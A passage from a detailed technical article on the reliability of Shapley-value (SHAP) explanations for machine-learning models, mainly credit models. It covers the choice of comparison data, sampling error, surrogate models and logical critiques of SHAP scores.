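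Conditional scores can also move in the wrong direction. In one of their examples, the model is 100·x + y and the data consist of three equally likely rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the prediction, but it lowers y's score from about +16 to about −8. The score falls because x is more likely to be 0 when y is 1, and the prediction is much lower when x is 0.

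Sundararajan and Najmi prefer scores computed against a single baseline, a method they call Baseline Shapley. They prove that it is the only method with a particular set of properties, including a score of zero for any feature the model ignores. Because these properties refer to the model itself, the proof avoids an objection to SHAP's original uniqueness theorem, which is that it leaves the choice of game open. The user still has to choose the baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge takes some thought.

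*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, by the Amazon researchers Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), makes a causal argument for the same side. It distinguishes a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. A person's income and home ownership may share causes or affect each other, but the program's inputs can each be changed separately, and its output depends only on them. The paper therefore argues for measuring an input's effect by setting that input and drawing the others from their usual distribution, which is interventional filling. This argument requires no knowledge of how the features affect each other outside the program. Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP's software was right and its theory wrong, and that attempts to improve the software with better conditional estimates were misguided.

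*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019), from the Norwegian Computing Center, starts from Lundberg and Lee's definition, in which v(S) is meant to be the best guess of the prediction from the known features. That guess should use what the known features reveal about the others, but Kernel SHAP ignores this information. Aas and colleagues changed only that step. Some of their versions give more weight to training rows that resemble the applicant on the known features, and others assume that the data follow a standard statistical distribution.

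In simulations with three features and a linear model, ordinary Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but every alternative did better once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten features, Kernel SHAP's average error was 1.182, compared with 0.199 for the best alternative. The version of Tree SHAP available then had almost the same error as Kernel SHAP, at 1.181.

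Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions. Many of the features overlap, so the researchers sorted them into 12 groups and added up the scores in each. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most under conditional filling and lowered it most under ordinary Kernel SHAP. A bank that relied on these scores could therefore give that customer opposite explanations of the same transactions, depending on which method it used.

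None of these experiments can settle which kind of filling is right, because each assumes an answer. Aas and colleagues counted the conditional scores as the true ones, so Kernel SHAP's "errors" are mostly differences from scores that its defenders don't accept as the true ones. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models on simulated data and smartphone motion data, and found that interventional scores came closer to each feature's true contribution. But they defined that contribution as the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is the formula for the interventional score in a linear model.

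### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which Lundberg co-wrote, argues that both kinds of score are legitimate and suit different purposes. Interventional scores are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional scores are true to the data because they spread credit among features that carry the same information.

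Their example of the first purpose is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a model on data from the online lender LendingClub to predict defaults, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score. Following each ranking, they moved up to ten features to their average values and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking, which is unsurprising because in a linear model like theirs the interventional score measures precisely what happens when a feature moves to its average. The test also changed one feature at a time, which real applicants often cannot do. Still, it shows that conditional scores can lead applicants to try to change features that have no effect on the decision.

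The second purpose is scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They used a type of linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. A biologist doesn't want to overlook a gene because the model picked a correlated one instead. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional one. Switching to a model that spreads weight across correlated genes worked about as well, and that model took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

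Credit for unused features can also be informative in lending. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health survey data on 25,535 people. They left out body mass index, but it still got a conditional score because it is correlated with the features in the model. If a lender's model left out ethnicity, a similar score could alert a reviewer that the model was using other features as a proxy for it. A score that Sundararajan and Najmi regard as a false alarm may therefore be useful to a reviewer who is looking for proxies rather than direct use. Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can find proxies too.

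This seems the most sensible position, and it favours interventional filling for most of what cloud customers do, because they usually want to know about a particular model. Interventional filling can still create unrealistic rows, however. Chen and colleagues say the best case is a model with independent features, because both methods then agree. Grouping related features can bring a model closer to this case. If the lender treats income and home ownership as a single feature, the pair gets +10 under either method, but the lender no longer learns which of the two features the model used.

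Conditional filling also involves more choices. The Norwegian Computing Center maintains a software package for this purpose called shapr. According to its documentation, Kernel SHAP may be "completely wrong" when features are highly dependent. The package offers several ways to estimate the missing values, including statistical distributions, decision trees and neural networks. A user who has settled on conditional scores must still pick a method, and the choice can change the scores.

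Neither method accounts for what would happen in the world if a feature changed. A pay rise may help an applicant clear their debts, for example, and the applicant would want the explanation of income's effect to include that. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that includes such effects and separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. This version requires knowing which features affect which, and a table of past applicants doesn't contain that information.

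### Amazon's answer to dependence

Amazon Web Services tells Clarify customers that Shapley values account for dependence between features. If two features are highly correlated, it argues, dropping either one might barely change the prediction, so testing them one at a time would make both seem unimportant. It says the Shapley value considers every possible combination of features to "address these potential dependencies".

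Shapley values can handle one kind of dependence, where the effect of one feature in the model depends on another. Suppose a model adds 20 points if an applicant has a high income or owns a home, and an applicant with both is compared with someone who has neither. Removing either feature alone doesn't change the score. Shapley values average over all coalitions and give each feature 10 points, which is reasonable.

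Considering every coalition does not settle how to score correlated features. The table for income and home ownership covers all four coalitions, yet the scores could be +10 and 0 or +5 and +5, depending on what the model receives when a feature is absent.

AWS also describes a different calculation from the one Clarify performs. It says that each combination of features corresponds to "a potential model", and that Clarify needs approximations because training all of those models is impractical. If the lender did retrain its model without the income column, the new model would rely on home ownership instead, and the retrained models would give each feature a score of +5. Clarify doesn't retrain the model. According to AWS's page on baselines, it replaces absent features with baseline values, which is interventional filling. Against the lender's whole table, this gives scores of +10 and 0,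 and taking more samples wouldn't turn one result into the other. Customers therefore shouldn't take AWS's statement as an assurance that Clarify has dealt with correlated features.

### Age bands and race categories

Analysts also often tidy the data before anyone runs an explanation, for example by replacing exact ages with age bands or merging small categories. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how these routine steps affect SHAP scores.

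Their main dataset was a 2018 census survey of 46,144 people in Virginia, with eight features. They trained XGBoost models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, first using exact ages, then using age bands that had either equal widths or equal numbers of people. They retrained the model each time and compared the size and rank of age's score for each person.

When age was divided into fewer bands, its average score was lower and it was the top feature for fewer people. Where it had been a person's top feature, it often dropped three to five places. In some cases its rank changed by as much as 20 places. This is possible with eight features because Hwang and colleagues split each categorical feature into one column per category.

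Since they retrained the models, some of this change is real. A model given only someone's age band has less information about age and may rely on it less. Hwang and colleagues ruled out this explanation in one example by keeping the model and the explainer fixed. They replaced a person's exact age with the median age of their band, using 12 bands of equal width. The score for age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first place to fifth. Because the example covers only one person, it shows that the effect can be large but not how common it is.

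This happens for much the same reason that history scored zero in the loan example. A feature gets little credit when the applicant's value matches the comparison data. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical 30-year-old loan applicant in a dataset where most people are older. Her exact age is unusual, so replacing it with other people's ages can change the prediction a lot. If the lender records only whether applicants are under 50, most of the others are in the same age band as her, and replacing her value usually doesn't change the prediction.

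Race categories had a similar effect. Hwang and colleagues began with four groups (White, Black, Asian and Other), then tried versions that kept one group separate and merged the rest. The average score for race fell in every version. It fell only slightly when White was the group kept separate, but race was then the top feature for far fewer people. Merging White people with Black or Asian people could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. A reviewer who sees a low score for race would therefore need to check how the data recorded race.

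Splitting a category into columns causes another problem, which Hwang and colleagues illustrate with smoking. If a model has one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker", an explanation can attribute a patient's low cancer risk to both columns or only one. Hwang and colleagues added up the scores of the race columns to get a total for race. Pliatsika recommends treating the columns as one feature from the start. Otherwise, interventional filling can combine one person's "smoker" value with another's "non-smoker" value and have the model score a patient who is both.

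Pliatsika proposes attaching a short card to every Shapley explanation to help readers understand the result. The card would list the explanation's purpose, the person and model, the outcome explained, the reference data, how features were grouped, how gaps were filled, and any approximation error. For the applicant with −35 for income, it would list a high earner with no heavy debts as the reference. The loan officer could then see why income came first, and ask for a different comparison if that one was wrong.

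## Sampling error and substitute models

Once a lender has chosen the comparison data and how to fill gaps, each applicant's Shapley values are fixed. Most cloud services return only estimates of them, because the exact calculation needs the model's output for every coalition, or combination of features. A service that can query a model but not inspect it cannot infer one coalition's value from the others, so it will miss a penalty that applies only to one coalition until it tries that coalition.

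Twenty features form more than a million coalitions. With 100 background rows instead of a single baseline, each coalition takes 100 predictions, so an exact explanation of one applicant would take about 105 million predictions. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) notes that even guaranteeing each score to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every model.

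### Kernel SHAP

Amazon's Clarify and Redshift use Kernel SHAP, which treats the problem as a regression. It looks for the scores that make this approximation as close as possible across coalitions:

v(S) ≈ v(no features) + the sum of the scores of the features in S

Lundberg and Lee showed that the best-fitting scores are the Shapley values, provided that each coalition counts in the fit with the weight

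w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

Here n is the number of features, s is the number of features in the coalition, and C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the fit must be exact for those two.

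An estimate takes four steps:

1. Query the model for the baseline and for the applicant. The scores must add up to the difference between the two outputs.
2. Draw coalitions at random, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. For each coalition, build a row with the applicant's values for the features in it and the baseline's values for the rest, and query the model.
4. Find the scores that have the required total and the smallest squared error over the sampled coalitions. The draw has already taken the weights into account, so every sampled coalition counts equally here.

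The toy loan model, with the high earner as baseline, has six coalitions besides the empty and full ones, each with a weight of 1/3. Fitting scores to all six gives −35 for income, 0 for history and −15 for debt, the same as the exact formula. The scores' sum still differs from the model's output by 15 points for four of the six. No other scores with the right total would fit better, because a sum of separate scores has no term for the joint effect of income and debt.

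If the features acted separately, the sum would fit every coalition, and a few samples would give the exact scores. With a joint effect, the scores depend on which coalitions are sampled. Suppose Kernel SHAP samples only two, income alone and debt alone. Income alone lowers the output from 80 to 60, and debt alone leaves it at 80, so the fit gives −20 to income and 0 to debt. The scores must add up to −50, so history gets the remaining −30. The applicant's clean record then appears to be the main reason for the low score, even though it makes no difference in any coalition.

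Real jobs draw hundreds or thousands of coalitions, so their errors are much smaller. The errors still arise in the same way, and the scores still add up to the correct total. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) estimated the scores for one census income prediction 250 times. Nearly all of the error was random variation between runs rather than consistent bias, so averaging several runs brings the scores closer to the exact values.

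### Sampled Shapley

Google's sampled Shapley method uses random orders of the features, called paths. For each path, it starts from the baseline row and switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values. It queries the model after each switch and credits the change in output to that feature, then averages each feature's credit over all the paths. With 25 paths, a 20-feature model needs fewer than 500 predictions, compared with the 2,088 coalitions that Clarify samples by default for live explanations.

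In the loan example, a path that switches income first gives income −20 and debt −30, while a path that switches debt first gives income −50 and debt 0. Neither path gives the exact scores of −35 for income and −15 for debt, and debt wrongly ranks first whenever more than five-sixths of the sampled paths switch income first. The table shows the probability of this error for 1 to 50 paths, the range Google Cloud allows, if the service draws the orders independently. The last column is for a variant of the model in which a high income adds 2 points instead of 20, so the exact scores are −17 for income and −15 for debt.

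| Paths | Typical error in debt's score (points) | Chance that debt wrongly ranks first | Same chance when the exact scores are −17 and −15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 5 | 6.7 | 1/32 | 50% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 11/1,024 | 38% |
| 25 | 3.0 | about 1 in 2,200 | 35% |
| 50 | 2.1 | about 1 in 1.7 million | 34% |

The typical error falls with the square root of the number of paths, so halving it takes four times as many. Google's suggested 25 paths are more than enough to get the order right for the original model, but for the variant, even the maximum of 50 gives the wrong main reason about a third of the time. A ranked list looks the same in both cases, so a reader needs the scores and their likely error to judge whether the order is reliable.

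Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer predictions than an older method that samples feature orders. The older method estimates each feature's score separately, whereas Kernel SHAP uses every prediction to estimate all the scores together.

### When the model consists of trees

Tree SHAP avoids sampling coalitions because it uses the model's structure. A decision tree puts each row through a series of tests until it reaches an end point, or leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees. When a row mixes the applicant's values with those of a reference row, only the features tested on the way to a leaf determine whether the row reaches it. Each leaf is therefore a simple game, much like the joint penalty in the toy model, and its Shapley values are easy to compute. By additivity, summing them over all the leaves gives the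 exact scores for the ensemble. Musco and Witter treat these scores as the true values when they test other estimators.

Tree SHAP needs access to a model's trees, so a service cannot use it on a model that it can only query. Tree SHAP also doesn't remove the randomness that comes from sampling background rows. If an analyst picks 100 background rows at random, the scores are exact for those 100, but another 100 would give slightly different scores.

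### Different explanations for the same prediction

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, the source of the earlier example of two runs with no top-three feature in common, measures how often such changes happen. The researchers used four datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network, a multilayer perceptron and the FT-Transformer. They held each model fixed and explained each test case five times, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare per case. Each run used a different random seed to select 100 background rows, the number widely used in SHAP's own tutorials.

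They compared each pair by the distance between the two sets of scores, the overlap between the two top-three lists, and the similarity of the full rankings, weighted toward the top ranks. To judge whether a difference was large, they simulated random scores and rankings and used the smallest average disagreement from these simulations as the threshold.

The explanations looked stable when measured by distance. With Kernel SHAP and 100 background rows, the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. The lists of top features changed much more often. The table gives Kernel SHAP's results for the FT-Transformer, which had the highest top-three rates.

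| Dataset | Features | Cases explained | Pairs of runs with different top-three sets | Pairs of runs with different top features | Cases where the five runs did not all have the same top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 9,192 | 24% | not reported | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

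On German Credit and Diabetes, most changes were lower down the list, and the top feature usually stayed the same. On Give Me Some Credit, whose models predict whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments, two-thirds of borrowers got at least two different top features in five runs. This is probably because many scores there are small and close together, as in the last column of the table for sampled Shapley. A tiny change in the scores can then reorder the features while barely changing a measure of distance.

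The variation on Give Me Some Credit probably comes from the choice of background rows, because the researchers allowed Kernel SHAP up to 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition of ten features. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions, so Kernel SHAP had to sample them. When the researchers used all 790 training rows as background in every run, the top three features still changed in roughly 9–13% of comparisons for the two neural networks under most of the ways of selecting rows. Since the rows were the same each time, these changes must come mostly from sampling coalitions. The seed setting did not control that sampling, so fixing a seed may not make explanations reproducible.

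A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. The researchers compared cases with predicted probabilities above 0.9 or below 0.1 with cases between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations generally varied more for the uncertain cases, but on Give Me Some Credit they varied more for the confident cases with several types of model. The German Credit applicant in the earlier example had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad risk, yet no feature made the top three in more than three of the five runs. That applicant was an extreme case, since three features made the top three in at least four runs for the median applicant in the same dataset.

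When the researchers replaced the random rows with 100 K-means cluster centres, the explanations hardly changed between runs, but they differed consistently from explanations that used the full training data as background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from this full-data reference in 89% of comparisons with K-means and in only 6% with random rows. The K-means explanations differed because cluster centres are a different comparison group from the people they summarise. Customers who rely on Clarify's default baseline, which also consists of cluster centres, may therefore see steady scores and wrongly conclude that these match a comparison with their whole dataset.

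### Changes after retraining

The researchers also retrained the model with different seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did, while on the two large ones, rerunning the explainer changed them more. A lender would need to treat these changes differently. Variation between runs on one model is noise, which more computing can reduce, but variation after retraining may reflect a real difference between two equally accurate models.

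*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how such differences arise in programs like XGBoost. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the previous ones. Suppose income and home ownership carry almost the same information. The first tree has to split on one of them, and picks it because of a trivial numerical difference. If it picks income, later trees become slightly more likely to pick income too, and this small advantage accumulates over thousands of trees. The model predicts about as well as it would have if the first tree had picked home ownership, but income gets most of the credit.

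To test this, Caraker and colleagues generated data with 50 features in ten groups of five, varied the correlation within groups, and repeated each experiment 50 times. They used Tree SHAP, which does not sample coalitions. They measured stability as the average correlation between the global rankings from different repetitions, where 1 means identical rankings. At a within-group correlation of 0.9, stability was 0.958 for the usual practice of explaining the best of 30 tuned models and 0.938 for a single model with about 15,000 trees. Averaging the SHAP scores of up to 30 independently trained models raised it to about 0.977. In a separate test, credit became more concentrated on one feature of a group as a single model grew, but not when the same number of trees was spread over independent models. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the differences in stability are small.

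The differences between methods were much larger on a real breast cancer dataset with 30 features, in which 21 pairs have correlations above 0.9. Caraker and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the training. The usual practice scored 0.376, so the ranking depended heavily on chance differences in training. Averaging over models that differed only in their seeds raised the score to 0.862. Their procedure, DASH, reached 0.925. It trains 200 models with varied settings, drops the less accurate ones, selects up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP scores. On California house prices, where correlations are weaker, DASH's improvement from 0.969 to 0.978 was not statistically significant.

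DASH took about three times as long as the usual practice in the synthetic tests (140 seconds against 44). A more important drawback for a lender is that an average over 30 models doesn't explain the one model used to refuse the applicant. If that model relies on income because of an accident in its first tree, a correct explanation should still credit income. Averaging suits an analyst who wants to know which features matter in the data. It would also suit a lender that deployed the average of the 30 models, because additivity would make the averaged scores the Shapley values of the deployed model.

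### Better estimates and their cost

The simplest way to reduce sampling error for a fixed model is to use more computation. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, increasing the background from 100 random rows to 1,600 cut the share of pairs of runs that disagreed on which features were in the top three from 49% to 19% for the FT-Transformer. But this takes 16 times as many predictions, and explaining the 9,000 test cases once with 100 rows and 1,024 coalitions already took about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

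Choosing coalitions more cleverly reduces sampling error with less computation. One technique, paired sampling, follows each coalition it draws with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. In the toy example, drawing income alone and debt alone gave history a score of −30. Adding their complements (debt with history, and income with history) gives the exact scores of −35, 0 and −15. Pairing cancels joint effects between two features, but not all those involving three or more. In Musco and Witter's experiments, it cut the error of their own estimator by a factor of about four or more. The SHAP library already uses it.

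Musco and Witter's estimator, Leverage SHAP, samples every size of coalition equally often, in line with the Shapley formula, which gives each size the same total weight. Kernel SHAP favours very small and very large coalitions, a choice that Musco and Witter call heuristic. On XGBoost models for eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's version of Kernel SHAP on average. With ten predictions per feature on a census income dataset, the typical error fell from about 10% of the overall size of the scores to about 6%. Musco and Witter's proof guarantees a good fit with a number of predictions that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The accuracy of the scores also depends on how well a plain sum fits the model, so strong joint effects still make the estimates worse.

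Clarify runs on the SHAP library, so the comparison is relevant to its customers. It matters less for them, however, because Clarify's default for live explanations comes to about 100 predictions per feature for a 20-feature model, ten times as many as in that test.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the results so far to choose the next coalition. Given the same total time, this method beat the best fixed schemes on average when each prediction took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand predictions were enough. Small credit models usually respond much faster, so the time spent choosing coalitions would probably outweigh the benefit.

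None of these estimators helps with the choice of background rows. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) proposes "compress then explain", which replaces random rows with a subset that an algorithm selects to match the whole dataset as closely as possible. This lowered the error by 20–45% on five benchmark datasets, and in wider tests it often matched the accuracy of random selection with a half to a third as many rows. Reducing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second. Kernel SHAP then took about 30 minutes to explain 9,000 cases, roughly a sixtieth of the time it took with the full data.

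A lower average error doesn't necessarily produce a steadier ranking. The method cut Kernel SHAP's error by 39% on Give Me Some Credit, one of those five datasets. When *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* tested the method on the same dataset with an FT-Transformer, the top feature still differed in 32.0% of run pairs, down from 42.9% with random rows. On German Credit and Diabetes, the top feature changed slightly more often with the method than with random rows.

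Some rankings will therefore stay uncertain with any practical amount of computation, so it makes sense to report the uncertainty. Covert and Lee showed how to calculate a confidence interval for each Kernel SHAP score during a run and use the intervals to decide when to stop sampling. *SHAP@k* (2023) applies such intervals to the narrower task of finding the top k features. Repeated runs can also show the uncertainty. For the German Credit applicant with the 94% prediction, five runs ranked savings anywhere from first to fourth and credit history anywhere from third to eleventh. A loan officer who saw those ranges would know not to give either as the main reason. But the ranges cover only the randomness in the calculation and would not reveal a badly chosen baseline.

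Customers of managed services can use only some of these remedies. They cannot replace the estimator, but Clarify lets them raise the number of samples, supply a compressed set of rows as the baseline, and run the job several times.

### Explaining a substitute

Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard avoids sampling coalitions by applying Tree SHAP to its LightGBM surrogate instead of the customer's model. The scores are quick to compute for any type of customer model, but their usefulness depends on how closely the surrogate matches that model.

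Microsoft describes a surrogate as a model that approximates the original's predictions "as accurately as possible", but its description of the method gives no measure of agreement. Analysts usually run both models on the same rows and compare the outputs. For yes-or-no decisions, they can count how often the two models agree. For numerical scores, a common measure is

R² = 1 − (average squared gap between the two models) / (variance of the deployed model's outputs)

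An R² of 1 means the surrogate's outputs are identical to the original model's, while an R² of 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average.

Both measures can be high while the explanations are wrong. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants, all with clean records. Forty-nine have high incomes and no heavy debts, 49 have low incomes and heavy debts, and two have high incomes and heavy debts. The deployed model is the original toy model, which penalises debt only at low incomes. The surrogate lacks that condition and subtracts 30 points for heavy debt at any income. The two models give the same score to 98 of the 100 applicants, and R² is 0.97.

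The surrogate gives the two high earners with heavy debts 50 points instead of 80, and anyone who compared the models' outputs for those two would notice the gap. The problem is less obvious for the 49 applicants with low incomes and heavy debts, because both models score them 30. As the earlier comparison of these models showed, the main reason for that score against the high-earner baseline is income in the deployed model and debt in the surrogate. All 49 would therefore get the wrong main reason from the surrogate. The difference comes from the mixed row of a high earner with heavy debts, on which the models are 30 points apart. Agreement on real applicants is a poor test of agreement on such mixed rows, particularly when few real applicants resemble them.

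A tree ensemble would probably learn this condition from a large enough dataset, but Caraker and colleagues' results suggest that the general problem is real. In their experiments, retraining could change the ranking of correlated features without meaningfully changing prediction accuracy. This evidence is indirect because they compared models trained on the same outcomes and looked only at global rankings. LightGBM also builds its trees one after another, so a surrogate may develop its own first-mover bias. It could then give most of the credit to income when the deployed model relies equally on income and home ownership.

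A more direct check is to run Kernel SHAP on the deployed model for a sample of applicants and compare the scores with the surrogate's, using the same reference rows for both. With ten features and one baseline row, a complete calculation takes 1,024 predictions per applicant. Checking 100 refused applicants would therefore take about 100,000 predictions, a thirtieth of the number Clarify used to explain the 1,000 German credit applications.

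## Whether an exact Shapley score measures importance

Suppose a lender chooses its comparison data carefully, explains the deployed model rather than a surrogate, and queries every coalition, so that each score is the exact Shapley value. Its staff will probably assume that features with high scores mattered and features with zero scores didn't. Since 2023, the computer scientists Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang, later joined by Olivier Létoffé, have argued that this assumption can be badly wrong even when the scores are exact. They think people who need rigorous explanations should stop using SHAP scores as currently defined.

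### A decisive feature that scores zero

*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) works through a simple example that Létoffé devised in 2024. The model has two features, A and B, which can each be 0 or 1. If A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is 0, the output is −2 when B is 0 and 2 when B is 1. All four inputs are equally likely, so the average output is 0.5.

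The case to explain is A = 1 and B = 1, where the output is 1. A alone determines that output. The Shapley values use v(S), the average output over the inputs that match the case on the features in S.

| Features known | Inputs in the average (A, B) | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 0.5 |
| A | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1.5 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 |

When A joins first, the average rises from 0.5 to 1, a contribution of +0.5. When A joins second, the average falls from 1.5 to 1, a contribution of −0.5. The two cancel, so A scores 0. B contributes +1 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so B scores 0.5. The scores add up to 0.5, the difference between the output and the average, as they should. But B gets all the credit even though A fixes the output.

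Many other pairs of numbers would work as well as −2 and 2. If the two outputs for A = 0 are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, then A scores 0 and B scores α, for any α other than zero. Setting α to 100 would give B a score of 100 without changing the model's outputs when A is 1. Outputs for inputs that have no bearing on the case can change the averages, and therefore the scores, which *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes as the critical limitation.

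Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, give a less abstract case. A college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student and 0 for everyone else, except that non-honours arts students get a 4, or a 7 if they come from an urban home. One honours student studies science and comes from an urban home. Her honours status alone fixes the prediction at 1, but its Shapley score is 0, while her urban home scores +0.083 and her science degree −0.5. If the model predicted 2 and 3 for the arts students instead of 4 and 7, her honours status would score +0.278 and rank first, even though the predictions for honours students would be the same.

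### How often scores and relevance disagree

The critics needed a precise standard for which features matter, and took one from logic. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, start from sets of features that guarantee a prediction. A set S is sufficient if

f(x) = f(applicant) for every input x that shares the applicant's values for the features in S

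A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. For models with numerical outputs, the user also sets a tolerance within which outputs count as equal.

Suppose the lender with the toy loan model refuses anyone who scores below 50. Low income and heavy debts together guarantee a refusal, but neither does alone, and repayment history makes no difference. Income and debt are therefore relevant to this applicant's refusal, and history is irrelevant. The Shapley scores compared with the high earner (−35 for income, 0 for history, −15 for debt) fit this. The scores compared with the low earner (0, +10 and −30) don't, because income gets 0 and history gets +10. However, these scores explain the applicant's points rather than the refusal itself.

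Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features, treating all inputs as equally likely. Each function has 16 inputs, which makes about 1.05 million cases. The last row of the table comes from Marques-Silva's 2026 talk.

| Disagreement | Functions with at least one such case | Upper limit on the share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 75% |
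| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 3.96% | 0.55% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The middle column counts a function if at least one of its 16 inputs shows the problem, so 61.72% doesn't mean that most explanations put features in the wrong order. The right-hand column divides the number of occurrences by the number of cases. This gives an upper limit on the share of cases affected, because one case can contain several occurrences. Misordering affects at most one case in ten, and the most alarming failure, an irrelevant feature in first place, affects fewer than one in 600.

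The rates were higher for models trained on data. Huang and Marques-Silva built decision trees from six public benchmark datasets with six to ten features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 31% of the 3,200 cases, with rates for individual datasets ranging from 3% to 59%. No relevant feature scored exactly zero. But these datasets are artificial logic problems, including a multiplexer and a parity puzzle, in which features act mainly in combination. A typical credit model probably has weaker joint effects and fewer disagreements between Shapley scores and relevance.

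Larger models can have these problems too. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that such functions exist for any number of features, though the proof does not show that they are common. With four features, it guarantees about 250 functions that give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score, while the search found 65,320. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a continuous model of two real-valued features that also fails. It has the same averages as the A and B example, and therefore the same scores of 0 and 0.5.

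None of these results gives a rate for a deployed lending model, whose inputs are neither binary nor equally likely. An exact zero for a decisive feature is probably rare in practice because its contributions must cancel perfectly. Ranking a decisive feature too low requires much less of a coincidence.

### The case for the score

A supporter of SHAP can reply that the critics are judging the score by something it was never meant to measure. Nobody disputes that A guarantees the output of 1, but the Shapley scores divide up the gap between this output and the average. Comparing the case with each of the four possible inputs shows why A's score is zero.

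| Reference input (A, B) | Its output | Gap to explain | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

Every row makes sense. Compared with (0, 1), the case has a lower output, and only A differs, so A gets the full −1. Compared with (0, 0), the output is higher and both features get some credit. A's overall score of zero is the average of a real positive effect and a real negative one. The student example works the same way. Her prediction of 1 is below the average of about 1.4. The average is that high because of the arts students, so it is reasonable to say she falls below it because she studies science. When the model's predictions for arts students change, the average changes, and so does the gap between it and her prediction.

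On this view, much of the problem comes from averaging over a mixed reference group, and a more specific group would remove some of it. A model in which each feature moves the output in only one direction would also remove some of it. The example model does not meet this condition, because raising A from 0 to 1 raises the output if B is 0 and lowers it if B is 1. If a lender constrains its model so that more income never lowers the output, then all of income's contributions against a single baseline have the same sign. They cannot cancel, so income's Shapley score is zero only if adding income never changes the output, whatever the coalition.

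*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) lists the existence of other definitions of the score as a possible objection, and Marques-Silva and colleagues hold that definitions based on a baseline are also inadequate. By their standard they are right, because with (0, 0) as the baseline, B still gets twice as much as A, although B is irrelevant to the case.

Their argument is also stronger for yes-or-no models, because nobody can attribute the scores to extreme outputs for other inputs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* includes a function with three features, in which the model copies either the second or the third, depending on the value of the first. A lender might use such a rule if it judged existing customers by its own records and new customers by a credit bureau's report. The model would refuse an existing customer with a bad internal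 record and a clean bureau report without using the report. With all inputs equally likely, the exact scores for approval are −0.25 for being an existing customer, −0.375 for the internal record and +0.125 for the bureau report.

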